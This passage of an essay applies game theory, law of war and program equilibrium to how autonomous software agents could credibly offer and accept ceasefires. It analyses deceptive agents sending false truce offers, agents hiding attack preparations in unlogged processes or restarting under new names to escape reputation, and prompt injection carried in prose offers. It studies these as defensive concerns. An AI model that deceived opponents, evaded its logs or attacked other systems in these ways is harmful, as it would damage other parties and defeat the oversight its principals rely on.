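Any sacrifice between 12 and 20 separates the sincere agent from the insincere one. These limits hold only if the opponent always responds to the signal. If it responds only 70% of the time, the expected gains fall to 14 for the sincere agent and 8.4 for the insincere one, so even the sincere agent would lose by sacrificing 15 to send the signal.

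Simply destroying resources also fails if the deceiver has more to gain than the sincere agent. If a successful trick is worth 30, any loss large enough to deter the deceiver will deter the sincere agent too. The signal must then make the deceiver lose more than the sincere agent does. Giving up a password that is useful only for attacks might barely affect a sincere agent but ruin a deceiver's plan.

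Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom to act. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight more believable. Similarly, an agent that wants a ceasefire can make its promise to stop more believable by giving up its means of attack.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes between sinking costs, which means taking a loss now whatever happens later, and tying hands, which means arranging to lose something later only if one breaks one's word. A leader can sink costs by mobilizing troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The model mostly concerns threats, but the advantage carries over to promises of peace. If an agent agrees to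 forfeit 15 for attacking during a truce, a deceiver still loses 3, while a sincere agent keeps its whole gain of 20 unless somebody wrongly blames it for an attack. At a 10% risk of that, the sincere agent loses 1.5 on average, compared with 15 for the sunk cost.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on its later conduct. Combining the two distinctions gives four types, each of which has an equivalent for programs:

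| | Sender pays in any case | Payment depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Pays now | Sunk cost: the agent deletes its own queued jobs | Reducible cost: it pays a deposit and gets it back if it keeps the truce |
| Pays later | Installment cost: it must leave some of its memory idle every hour | Tied hands: it owes a penalty if it attacks |

In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Refundable deposits may therefore suit agents that can't afford much, provided someone both sides trust can hold the money.

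### Building trust from small stakes

Two agents that would both keep a truce may still fight because neither knows that the other would keep it. According to Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), costly signals can solve this problem if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) present a two-round version of Kydd's model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A benign player has the payoffs in the stag hunt table above. A hostile player gets 2 for attacking a peaceful opponent and 1 for mutual peace, and its other payoffs are the same as a benign player's. Each player knows its own type but not the other's, and the stakes in the first round can be smaller or larger than in the second.

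Suppose each player thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is benign. Players trust anyone who stops in the first round, and benign players stop again in the second round only if both stopped in the first. The table shows each type's expected total over both rounds if other benign players stop in the first round and hostile ones attack.

| First-round stakes, as a multiple of the second | Benign player: stop or fight | Hostile player: stop or fight | What happens |
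|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 or 0.07 | 0.60 or 0.13 | Hostile players stop too, to set up a later attack |
| 1 | 0.67 or 0.33 | 0.33 or 0.67 | Only benign players stop |
| 3 | 0.67 or 1.00 | −0.33 or 2.00 | Nobody stops |

At medium stakes, stopping is therefore proof of good intentions. If t is the chance that the other player is benign and is below one half, the stakes α must satisfy

2t < α < 2t/(1 − 2t)

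When trust t is one third, the stakes α can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. Some suitable α exists for every value of t, which is why Kydd concluded that even very distrustful players can reassure each other. But at t = 0.1 the range is only 0.20 to 0.25, so an agent that slightly misjudges its opponent's trust will choose stakes that fail.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and paid them according to these payoffs. As the model predicts, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the peaceful first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. When players had only a one-third chance of facing a benign opponent, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate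 stakes.

Reassurance may also be better at preventing fights than at ending them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups whose members meet in turn, each remembering only one possibly mistaken impression of the other group. In this model, costly private signals prevent some conflicts but do not shorten those that have started. If signals can leak, a publicly known failure to make peace makes later opponents more distrustful and can prolong the conflict, while a publicly known success can bring lasting peace. The result for private signals depends on the players' poor memories, so programs that keep full records might do better.

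### Osgood's GRIT

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to start reducing tension without waiting for an agreement. Osgood called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. The database program could follow it like this:

1. Announce a small concession in advance and say that it is part of a plan to end the fight. For example, the program says that it will release 2 of its 40 gigabytes of memory at noon.
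2. Invite the opponent to respond with a step of its own, which need not be the same kind of step.
3. Release the memory at noon exactly as announced, even if the opponent has not replied.
4. Make further concessions for some time even without a response, and make larger ones if the opponent reciprocates.
5. Stay able to defend itself throughout. If the opponent attacks, the program answers that attack in proportion and then returns to the plan.

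According to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, each step in GRIT, Charles Osgood's strategy for reducing tension through conciliatory moves, should be small and reversible enough not to endanger security. President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he made a conciliatory move toward the Soviet Union in 1963, and the two countries signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that year. This one case can't show that GRIT caused the treaty, especially since both sides already had strong reasons to avoid nuclear war.

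Kydd's model suggests that the steps need to grow because early replies are weak evidence. A deceiver that expects to seize 40 gigabytes later could match a release of 2 gigabytes and still gain overall. An agent may learn little if its steps never grow, but it could lose its defenses before it has learned enough if they grow too fast.

*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) compared GRIT with other strategies over 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of 32 groups and 32 individuals faced one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intentions, announced its moves and retaliated against some attacks. A second opponent used its announcements to deceive, and a third played tit-for-tat (copying the other player's previous move). Laboratory work has given GRIT some support, but no attack in a game like this can lock a player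 out permanently, whereas an attack on a server might.

### What a program could give up

The same acts that would make convincing signals between people may cost a program nothing, because software is easy to copy and restore.

| Signal | Why it could deter a deceiver | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a held resource, such as memory | The opponent can use it at once | The agent has spare capacity or can seize the memory back |
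| Giving up an access right | An attack would need that access | The agent has a second password, or its principal issues a new one |
| Opening its logs | They would show preparations for an attack | The agent prepares in a process that writes to a different log |
| Pausing first | The opponent can recover or strike in the meantime | A copy on another machine goes on fighting |

Suppose an agent deletes work worth 15 to show that it is sincere, but it has a backup of 90% of that work. It loses only 1.5, so a deceptive agent that gains 12 from a false truce still comes out 10.5 ahead. Threatening an agent's reputation fails in a similar way if its principal can restart it under a new name.

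Accepting a loss is a more convincing sign that an agent wants to stop if the agent can't reverse the loss by itself. For example, an administrator could revoke one of the agent's access rights and refuse to restore it before a set time. The loss must also matter under the agent's objective.

Open logs also reveal an agent's weaknesses, not only its intentions. An honest agent that shows it has no backups may invite the attack it was trying to prevent. It could limit this risk by showing only the commands it has sent against its opponent.

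### What a mediator adds

A mediator can remove the risk of making the first offer. Suppose programs A and B each privately tell the server's administrator whether they would accept a truce, and the administrator announces one only if both agree. If A agrees and B refuses, B never learns that A was willing. A mediator can also propose terms, hold deposits and confirm that each side has made its concession. APARC's *Decoding Diplomacy* summarizes Mastro and Siegel's research on the Vietnam War. They argue that outside mediators can make talking less risky by providing guarantees.

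Min finds, however, that pressure from outsiders also attracts sides that want talks only to gain time, because it makes talks less embarrassing to offer and harder to refuse. Ukraine rejected a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire in October 2022 because it suspected that Russia would use the time to rebuild its forces, and Russian sources later confirmed the suspicion. An administrator that forces programs to negotiate should therefore expect some of them to use the talks to prepare an attack.

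Language models could serve as mediators. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 40 scenarios based on real disputes in areas such as business, healthcare and law. Other language-model agents played the disputants, and the researchers kept only scenarios that these agents had failed to resolve in three attempts without a mediator. The mediator could see the conversation and the background but not the parties' private preferences, and it decided before each turn whether to speak. The researchers also varied conditions such as the parties' tempers, cultural backgrounds and negotiating styles, for a total of 600 runs per mediator.

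The main measure was how much of the remaining disagreement the mediator removed. If the parties would reach an agreement score of 0.4 out of 1 by themselves and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the gap. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% on average, and the average across all eight models was 25.9%. A mediator can narrow a disagreement without ending it, so these figures are not the share of disputes settled.

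The two mediators that responded fastest when agreement slipped, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, closed only 19.9% and 15.7% of the gap. Yun and colleagues found that they intervened too often with little effect. Every mediator did 19 to 64 points worse when the parties were competitive than in the standard condition, so mediation may also work less well between agents that are already fighting.

The benchmark probably understates what the best AI mediators can do, because the two proprietary models it tested were small versions built for speed and low cost. But its disputants could only talk, so it did not test whether a mediator can persuade agents to stop while they can still damage each other, or whether the agents would keep the agreement afterward.

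## Recognizing an offer and telling it from a trick

Suppose the database program finds a message in a shared folder that reads "I will stop deleting your jobs at noon if you stop deleting mine." It has to work out whether this is an offer, whether the sender is able to make it, and whether the sender means it. The text could be left over from a test, or it could come from a third program that has no control over the attacks, or from the simulation program, which plans to attack just after noon. Armies face the same problem with white flags, and the law of war has rules on their use.

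### The white flag and perfidy

A white flag can mean that a force wants to talk or that it wants to surrender. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, the enemy may not attack an envoy who carries a white flag and has one side's authority to negotiate. But the enemy commander does not always have to receive the envoy and need not agree to anything.

People who surrender get stronger legal protection than a force that offers a ceasefire. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also protects people whom the attacker should have recognized as surrendering, even if the attacker did not. A force that only offers a ceasefire remains a lawful target until the other side agrees.

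Pretending to negotiate under a flag of truce and pretending to surrender are both examples of perfidy. SOFREP's *How the White Flag Became a Symbol of Surrender* reprints the protocol's definition of perfidy, which is winning an enemy's trust in a legal protection with the intent to betray that trust. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Distinctive or protective emblems, signs and signals*, the ban on misusing the white flag applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. Camouflage, decoys and most other deception remain lawful.

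The ban on false surrender exists because troops who have seen an enemy surrender and then open fire are unlikely to trust the next white flag, even if it is real. A designer could give an agent a similar rule, allowing it to hide its strength and plans but never to send a false offer to stop fighting.

### Can a machine recognize surrender?

Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, would have difficulty recognizing surrender even if they could reliably tell a tank from a truck. Part of the problem is perception, because a weapon that can find a soldier in a smoky street must also detect that the soldier has dropped a rifle, left cover and raised both hands.

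The larger problem is intent. Signals for surrender vary between countries and kinds of military unit, so Sparrow holds that recognizing surrender means recognizing intent. People who surrender intend to stop fighting, intend the enemy to see this, and intend their signal to be so clear that missing it would be negligent. Conduct alone can mislead, because troops may stop firing when a weapon flies over simply in the hope that it will pass, which is neither surrender nor perfidy.

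A weapon that accepted every surrender signal as genuine would be easy to fool, since its targets could raise their hands whenever it arrived and start shooting again after it left. If it were designed to attack people who had tricked it before, it would need very strong evidence that both the earlier surrender and the new one were false. A drone also can't take prisoners. Soldiers who surrender to one may be entitled to rejoin the fight if nobody collects them within a reasonable time, which might lead their enemies to regard every surrender to a drone as a trick.

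Sparrow makes an exception for weapons on a "tight leash", which reach their targets soon after launch and choose among a few targets that a person is already watching. That person can check for signs of surrender before firing. A heavy torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the target ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime. Sparrow is undecided about weapons on a "long leash", such as an undersea drone that hunts for ships over a wide area, because nobody checks whether a particular target has surrendered.

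The same distinction is useful for software. An agent sending a command that deletes a file within milliseconds needs to check for an offer only once, just before sending it, but a script that attacks every hour for a week should check before each run.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics such as Sparrow require more of machines than the law does. The law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and it doesn't require their enemies to detect hidden intentions. The recognized gestures also make the person surrendering less dangerous, because a soldier who has laid down a rifle and raised both hands can't easily shoot. Wood argues that machines can recognize such gestures and that some already do, citing reports that South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender and recognize several signs of it.

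The published evidence for this ability is thin. Wood's sources on the sentry guns date from 2015, and Wood attributes the claim that they have this ability to others. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a trusted human-AI network for humanitarian benefit*, show video frames in which an image recognition program correctly labeled a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. They suggest that software could detect surrender as a change from holding a gun to standing away from it with raised hands. These examples show that the task is feasible, but they include no error rates for smoke, darkness or deliberate deception.

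Sparrow and Wood disagree less than they seem to. Sparrow grants that machines could probably recognize surrender when a tank crew turns the turret backward, opens the hatches and climbs out, or when a warship signals with flags and lights. Wood grants that using a weapon with poor sensors may be unlawful in some places. They differ on the facts about aircraft. Sparrow finds no widely agreed way for a plane to surrender in air combat. Wood cites the waggling of wings, but accepts that pilots fighting from beyond visual range would need to use radio.

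Wood's argument is less helpful for ceasefires than for surrender. An agent that offers a ceasefire usually keeps its weapons, passwords and running processes, so the offer does not make it less dangerous. Its opponent may recognize the offer easily but still have to judge what the agent intends.

### Signals made for machines

An agent's task is easier if both sides use a machine-readable signal. Sparrow considers "surrender beacons", devices that would transmit an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Ships, aircraft and armored vehicles could carry them, but insurgents and many foot soldiers would not have them. Unless weapons also recognized a white flag, anyone whose beacon broke could not surrender.

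Existing signals are also hard for many sensors to detect. A red cross painted on an ambulance may not show up in an infrared image. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes an artillery shell, the SMArt 155, that checks a target's shape, material and temperature and attacks without human approval if two of the three match. An armored ambulance built on the same chassis as a troop carrier could plausibly meet those criteria. Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that weapons could detect by radar and infrared as well as in visible light, with encryption and authentication to prevent misuse.

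The Whiteflag Protocol is an open standard for messages between parties in war and disaster zones, including opponents. It uses a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers so that no single party can secretly change it. Its messages include protective signs, emergency signals and status reports. The sender can encrypt a message for chosen recipients, and the record proves that the message existed and where it came from. Devitt and colleagues, one of whom works for the foundation behind Whiteflag, rate its technical readiness at level 5 of 9, meaning that it works in tests but still needs trials under operational conditions.

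The Red Cross's digital emblem would mark hospital servers, aid databases and similar systems that international law protects, according to *IHL’s lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D’Cunha and Vignati, 2026). Its purpose is narrower than that of a ceasefire offer, but it raises the same engineering question of how an attacker can trust a signal from its target. According to La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026), only a prototype existed when the ICRC began the project's operational phase in July 2026. Engineers still had to test and standardize it.

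Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for such a system in *Digital Emblems*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. They reason that attackers will respect an emblem only if they are confident that a target can't fake it and that checking it won't warn the target of an attack, as it could if a server's owner were able to see who had looked for its emblem. An agent at war might want the same secrecy when it reads a ceasefire offer, since visible interest could make it look weak.

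The prototype is called ADEM, for Authentic Digital Emblem. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes an emblem as a short file that lists the protected addresses and the emblem's start and expiry dates. A hospital signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An authority such as a government can sign a second file, called an endorsement, to confirm that the public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The check has eight possible results, from "unsigned" to "endorsed-trusted". Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem with a valid signature from an unknown key, because anybody can create a key.

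A ceasefire offer could use the same parts:

| Part of the offer | What the receiver can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | The message is an offer to stop | Who wrote it |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key wrote it, and nobody has changed it since | Whether somebody stole the key |
| Endorsement by the principal | The principal allows this agent to make offers | Whether the agent controls every process that is attacking |
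| Start and expiry times | The offer is current, not an old one that somebody has sent again | Whether the sender will keep its word |

The fixed format also protects the agent reading it. A language-model agent can understand an offer in ordinary prose, but the prose may contain instructions meant to take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection. This is harder to do in a message that has room only for times, process names and a signature. Agents that trained together may have learned their own signals, which an outside agent could easily miss.

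Authentication proves who sent a message, but not whether the sender is sincere. The simulation program can sign a false offer as easily as a true one. Devitt and colleagues make a similar point about blockchains, which make records more reliable but don't show whether the other party has goodwill or integrity. A signature can still discourage lying, because the sender can't later deny having made the offer, but only if the sender has a reputation to lose.

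### How likely sincerity must be

The receiver can't be certain that an offer is sincere, so it needs to know how much doubt it can accept. Let q be the probability that the offer is sincere. Let G be what the agent gains from real peace and L what it loses if the offer is a trick, both measured against fighting on. Accepting is worth qG − (1 − q)L on average, so the agent should accept if

q > L/(L + G)

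If the database program would lose 60 from a trick and gain 20 from real peace, the threshold is 60/80 = 0.75. The program should refuse an offer it thinks is 70% likely to be sincere, even though it would probably be turning down a real peace. If it would instead lose 20 from a trick and gain 60 from real peace, the threshold would be 0.25, and the program should accept some offers that are probably tricks.

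This rule applies to ceasefire offers, which an army is free to refuse. It does not apply to soldiers who surrender, because the law protects them even when the risk of sparing them outweighs the expected benefit. Sparrow notes that attacking people who appear to surrender is legitimate only when it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending.

To estimate q, the agent starts with its opinion of the opponent and revises it when a signal arrives. Suppose 90% of sincere agents send a certain signal, such as releasing some memory in advance, and 30% of deceivers send it too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sender is sincere is

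0.9 × prior / (0.9 × prior + 0.3 × (1 − prior))

where the prior is the chance that the agent gave to sincerity before the signal.

| Prior | After the signal | Decision at a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18) = 0.67 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12) = 0.82 | Accept |

The same signal can therefore justify peace with one opponent but not with another. The dividing line is a prior of 0.5, which the signal raises to exactly 0.75. Silence should also change the agent's estimate, for example from 0.6 to about 0.18, because 70% of deceivers stay silent but only 10% of sincere agents do.

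An agent that starts at 0.4 can still reach an agreement by asking for a signal that deceivers would lose more by sending. If only 10% of them would send it, the estimate rises to 0.86. The agent can also reduce the harm a trick would do. If the database program first backs up its files, so that its loss from an attack falls from 60 to 20, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the original signal is enough. Asking for the same signal twice would achieve little, since a deceiver that has sent it once will probably send it again.

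Doubt about who sent the offer can also change the decision. Suppose the agent with a prior of 0.6 believes there is a 10% chance that the message is forged, and that acting on a forgery would do as much harm as falling for a trick. The probability of real peace is then 0.9 × 0.82, or about 0.74, which is just below the threshold for accepting. If a signature removed this doubt, the agent would accept, even though it had learned nothing new about the opponent's intentions.

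The 30% is the least reliable number in this calculation because it describes how deceivers have behaved so far, and they can adapt. If all of them learn to send the signal, an agent whose estimate starts at 0.6 ends up at 0.57. The ban on perfidy is meant to prevent this kind of decline by punishing those who misuse the signal. Programs would need some equivalent, such as an administrator who removes the access rights of any agent that breaks a signed offer. Without one, the agent should base its estimate on recent encounters and expect the signal to become less reliable as more opponents learn about it.

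### The coordinated-attack problem

Two agents that trust each other completely can still fail to stop together if their messages may get lost. Computer scientists call this the coordinated-attack problem, or the two generals problem, after the usual story of two allied generals who must attack at the same time but can communicate only by messengers the enemy may capture. In a ceasefire, the two sides must stop at the same time, and a side that stops alone is exposed.

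Suppose program A sends program B the message "Let us both stop at noon." A has no confirmation that the message arrived, so it can't safely stop. B receives it and replies "Agreed." B has no confirmation that its reply arrived, and if it did not, A will keep fighting. A can confirm the reply, but then A has no confirmation that B received that message. The same problem recurs however many confirmations they exchange, because the sender of the latest one can't tell whether it arrived.

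Exchanging more messages can't fix this. Suppose a procedure guarantees that either both programs stop or neither does, and gets them to stop after as few delivered messages as possible. The last of those messages might be lost. Its sender can't detect the loss and will stop anyway, so the guarantee requires the other program to stop without receiving the message. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number of messages was minimal. So a procedure can give the guarantee only if the programs never stop or would stop without exchanging any messages.

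The programs lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one level, so no finite number of messages can create common knowledge.

The result rules out certainty, but an agent can still accept an offer if the other side is likely enough to stop. Suppose B agrees to stop at noon and A promises to stop if it receives B's reply. If the network loses 1% of messages, B can be 99% sure that A will stop, which is far above the acceptance threshold of 0.75. With the earlier gain of 20 and loss of 60, stopping is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 60 = 19.2 to B. If B sends its reply three times and the losses are independent, the chance that none arrives is one in a million. But a broken connection could stop all three copies, so it is safer to send them by different routes or at different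 times.

### Start times and late shots

Armies deal with the same uncertainty by agreeing on a future time to stop. Shortly after 5 a.m. on November 11, 1918, German and Allied delegates signed the armistice that ended the fighting of the First World War. Fighting on land and in the air was to end six hours later, at 11 a.m. French time. The Allied commander, Ferdinand Foch, sent the order at once, and headquarters had the rest of the morning to pass it to the trenches by radio, telephone and messenger.

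The delay gave officers time to repeat and confirm the order, and it let each unit stop at the set time by its own watch rather than whenever it happened to hear the news. Soldiers still could not be certain that everyone else would stop, but the armistice did not depend on that certainty. Some guns fired after eleven, and a German force in East Africa fought on for days until the news reached it. Neither side treated this late fighting as a reason to resume the war. The armistice required 48 hours' notice before a side could end it, even over a breach of the terms, so one stray shell could not end it automatically.

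Fighting in the First World War continued until the armistice took effect. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that about 2,700 men died on the last day, and some American commanders ordered attacks that morning although they knew the armistice was coming. A ceasefire should therefore start as soon as the order has had time to reach everyone.

For programs the delay can be much shorter. If repeated messages reach every process within 10 seconds, the two sides could set the ceasefire to start 15 seconds ahead. They would also need a grace period, during which a late attack does not count as a violation. If their clocks may differ by 1 second, a command may take 2 seconds to arrive, and a script that misses the order may run once more within the next minute, the grace period should be at least 63 seconds.

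A deceiver could use those 63 seconds for one last unpunished attack, so the agent should include the possible damage in L when deciding whether to accept. The agreement can reduce this risk by excusing only commands issued before the start time, or by requiring the attacker to restore whatever a late command destroyed. A deceiver can put a false time on a command, so the restoration rule is easier to enforce, but it works only for reversible damage.

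## Making a promise to stop binding

If two agents agree to stop at noon, either can attack a second later. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section, attacking a peaceful opponent earns 5 instead of 3, so the commitment problem arises again. Fear of retaliation can keep agents to their word, as a later section explains, but not when the first attack would leave the victim unable to retaliate. An agent can also make its promise binding by putting something of value at risk, relying on an outside enforcer, or writing the promise into code that its opponent can read.

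### Deposits and contracts

Suppose each agent leaves a deposit with the server's administrator at the start of every round and forfeits it for attacking. An agent gains 2 by attacking a peaceful opponent, so if the administrator always detects attacks, any deposit above 2 makes attacking a net loss. If the administrator detects only half of attacks, an attacker loses half of its deposit on average, so the deposit must exceed 4.

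False accusations raise the price further. Let d be the chance that the administrator detects an attack and f the chance that it blames a peaceful agent. The deposit D must then satisfy

D > 2/(d − f)

If 50% of violations are detected and a peaceful agent has a 10% chance of being falsely blamed each round, the deposit must exceed 5 and the peaceful agent loses about 0.5 per round. If the chance of false blame is 30%, the deposit must exceed 10 and the peaceful agent loses about 3 per round, which is its entire gain from the ceasefire.

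The deposit also has to exceed everything the attacker could gain. An attack that locks the opponent out for ten rounds earns the attacker 5 instead of 3 in each round, so only a deposit of more than 20 would deter it, and an agent may not have that much. If a forfeited deposit goes to the victim, each agent gains by faking evidence of an attack, and if the administrator keeps it, the administrator gains by ruling that an attack happened.

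A contract can set a fine in place of a deposit. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let one learning agent propose a rule for transferring reward between agents. The rule took effect only if every agent accepted it. Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which any agent that attacks transfers 1.5 units of reward to the other. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff and then B's.

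| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A fights, B stops | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both fight | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, each agent does better by stopping, whatever the other does. Both have reason to sign, since each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it. Christoffersen and colleagues proved more generally that if agents can observe everything that happens and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, they maximize their total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats.

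They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including simulations of shared harvests, pollution and traffic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at every group size. Agents that could only reward each other voluntarily did not, because nothing committed them to giving the rewards. In the more complex games, agents had to practice under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose. Agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all of them, except in the two-agent harvest game, where the agents had little conflict to resolve.

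The theorem does not guarantee fairness. The agent that proposes the contract can take the whole gain from peace, leaving the others no better off than without a deal. If more than one agent can make proposals, the result may not even be efficient. More importantly for a ceasefire, the software applied the fines automatically, so no agent could refuse to pay. Two programs on a real server would need somebody to collect the fines.

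### Outside guarantors and small steps

The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in the 1990s that civil wars are hard to end by negotiation because the fighters must disarm, which leaves them open to attack with nobody to enforce the deal. On this view, settlements last when an outside power promises to protect both sides while they disarm.

A server's administrator could do the same for two programs. If it undoes an attack with probability r, leaving the attacker with nothing, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5 × (1 − r), which is less than the 3 from keeping the ceasefire once r is above 0.4. A guarantor therefore doesn't have to undo every attack, but it needs power over both sides, and they must expect it to use that power. The guarantee fails if the administrator works for one of the two principals, stops paying attention, or can't reverse the damage. Agents on networks that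 belong to rival companies or states may have no common administrator.

Agents without a strong guarantor can disarm in small reciprocal stages. Suppose A and B divide one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma into ten stages, each with a tenth of the original payoffs. At each stage, both give up one more means of attack, and if either attacks, the other fights for the rest of the stages. An attacker gains 0.2 in that stage but loses 0.2 in every later one. In the last stage, there are no later losses to deter an attack, so the problem of a known last round returns. A deposit of slightly more than 0.2 would deter that attack, whereas disarming all at once would require a deposit of more than 2.

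Giving up the means of attack in steps works only if each agent can detect an attack before taking its next step, and only if those means can be divided into small pieces. If a single password gives control of the whole machine, surrendering nine lesser passwords first makes little difference.

### Programs that read each other

The devices so far need somebody to hold money or use force. Programs have another option, because one program can read another as a file. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers two programmers who each decide whether to let others use their disk space, a choice with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Instead of choosing directly, each submits a program that reads the other program and then decides. In terms of a ceasefire, both could submit this one:

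```
if other_program == this_program:
    stop
else:
    fight
```

If both programmers submit this program, the texts match, both programs stop, and each programmer gets 3. If one submits anything else, the texts differ and the other's program fights, so the one who deviated gets at most 1. Neither programmer can do better by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. The code carries out the promise "I will stop if you do" even if the programs meet only once.

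Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their best to keep its payoff low. The outcome can be lopsided. If A's program always stops and B's stops only 60% of the time, A gets 1.8 on average and B gets 3.8. A still has no reason to change its program, because the alternative is 1.

Exact matching is fragile. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, notes that one extra space in the code would make the two programs fight. Writing the same rule the other way around, as "if the programs differ, fight; otherwise stop," would have the same effect. Two teams that never spoke would almost certainly write different code, and a security update to one program would break an existing match.

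One way around this is to write a program that stops if it can prove that its opponent stops, and fights otherwise. Two copies of this program will both stop, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both copies stop. If it were provable, both copies would find the proof and stop, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies stop. Each copy finds this proof and stops.

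The method works despite differences in wording, but it requires proofs about the opponent's behavior. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. If so, the method would not work with most of today's agents.

Running the opponent's program is easier than proving things about it. The obvious rule is to simulate the opponent and copy whatever it does. But if both programs follow this rule, A simulates B, which simulates A, which simulates B, and neither ever decides. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small random chance of stopping without looking:

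```
with probability 0.05:
    stop
otherwise:
    run other_program against this_program
    do whatever it did
```

Each level of simulation now has a 5% chance of being the last. The chain is 20 programs long on average, and the chance that it goes past 100 is about 0.6%. When it ends, the innermost program stops fighting, the one simulating it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both real programs stop every time. An opponent that always fights gets only 1.2 on average against this program, compared with 3 for stopping. The program loses very little to such an opponent, since it stops by mistake only one time in twenty. Lowering the 5% chance would cut this loss but lengthen the simulations.

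*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that, with suitable settings, this program and several proof-based ones also stop fighting each other, so two teams would not need to choose the same method. The program that checks for exact copies fights all of them.

Simulation is harder with three agents because each program has to simulate two others. If each program has a 5% chance of stopping, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number grows without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine how deep to simulate. Simulating a real agent would also require its memory, instructions and view of the server, and the simulation would have to run where it could do no damage.

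Few opponents would hand over all of this, but partial access can still help. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that outsiders may be able to question a deployed model without seeing its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or may know only which family of models it belongs to. They therefore gave each program only a probability for each program it might be facing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency let agents sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in simulated populations where the more successful programs spread.

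### Bargaining with partial commitments

Program equilibrium assumes that both sides choose complete programs at the same time and that neither could do better with a different one. A model that Anthony DiGiovanni published through the Center on Long-Term Risk in June 2026 drops both assumptions. It divides bargaining into two phases, before and after a time T, the first moment when both agents know the single program each has committed to.

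Before T, an agent can bind itself bit by bit. It might rule out ever accepting less than half of the memory, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor with known goals, and leave the rest open while it learns more. It can also prepare, and open or close the channels through which it learns about the other side's commitments. Closing a channel can make sense for A if B would commit to a high demand only because it expects A to hear of it and give way. But B may close its own channel for the same reason, and then neither learns that their demands clash.

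After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demands and what it will do if talks fail, such as leaving the memory alone or attacking. The demands can depend on the other program. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that its opponent would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Bargaining ends when the programs agree or when both have locked in incompatible demands.

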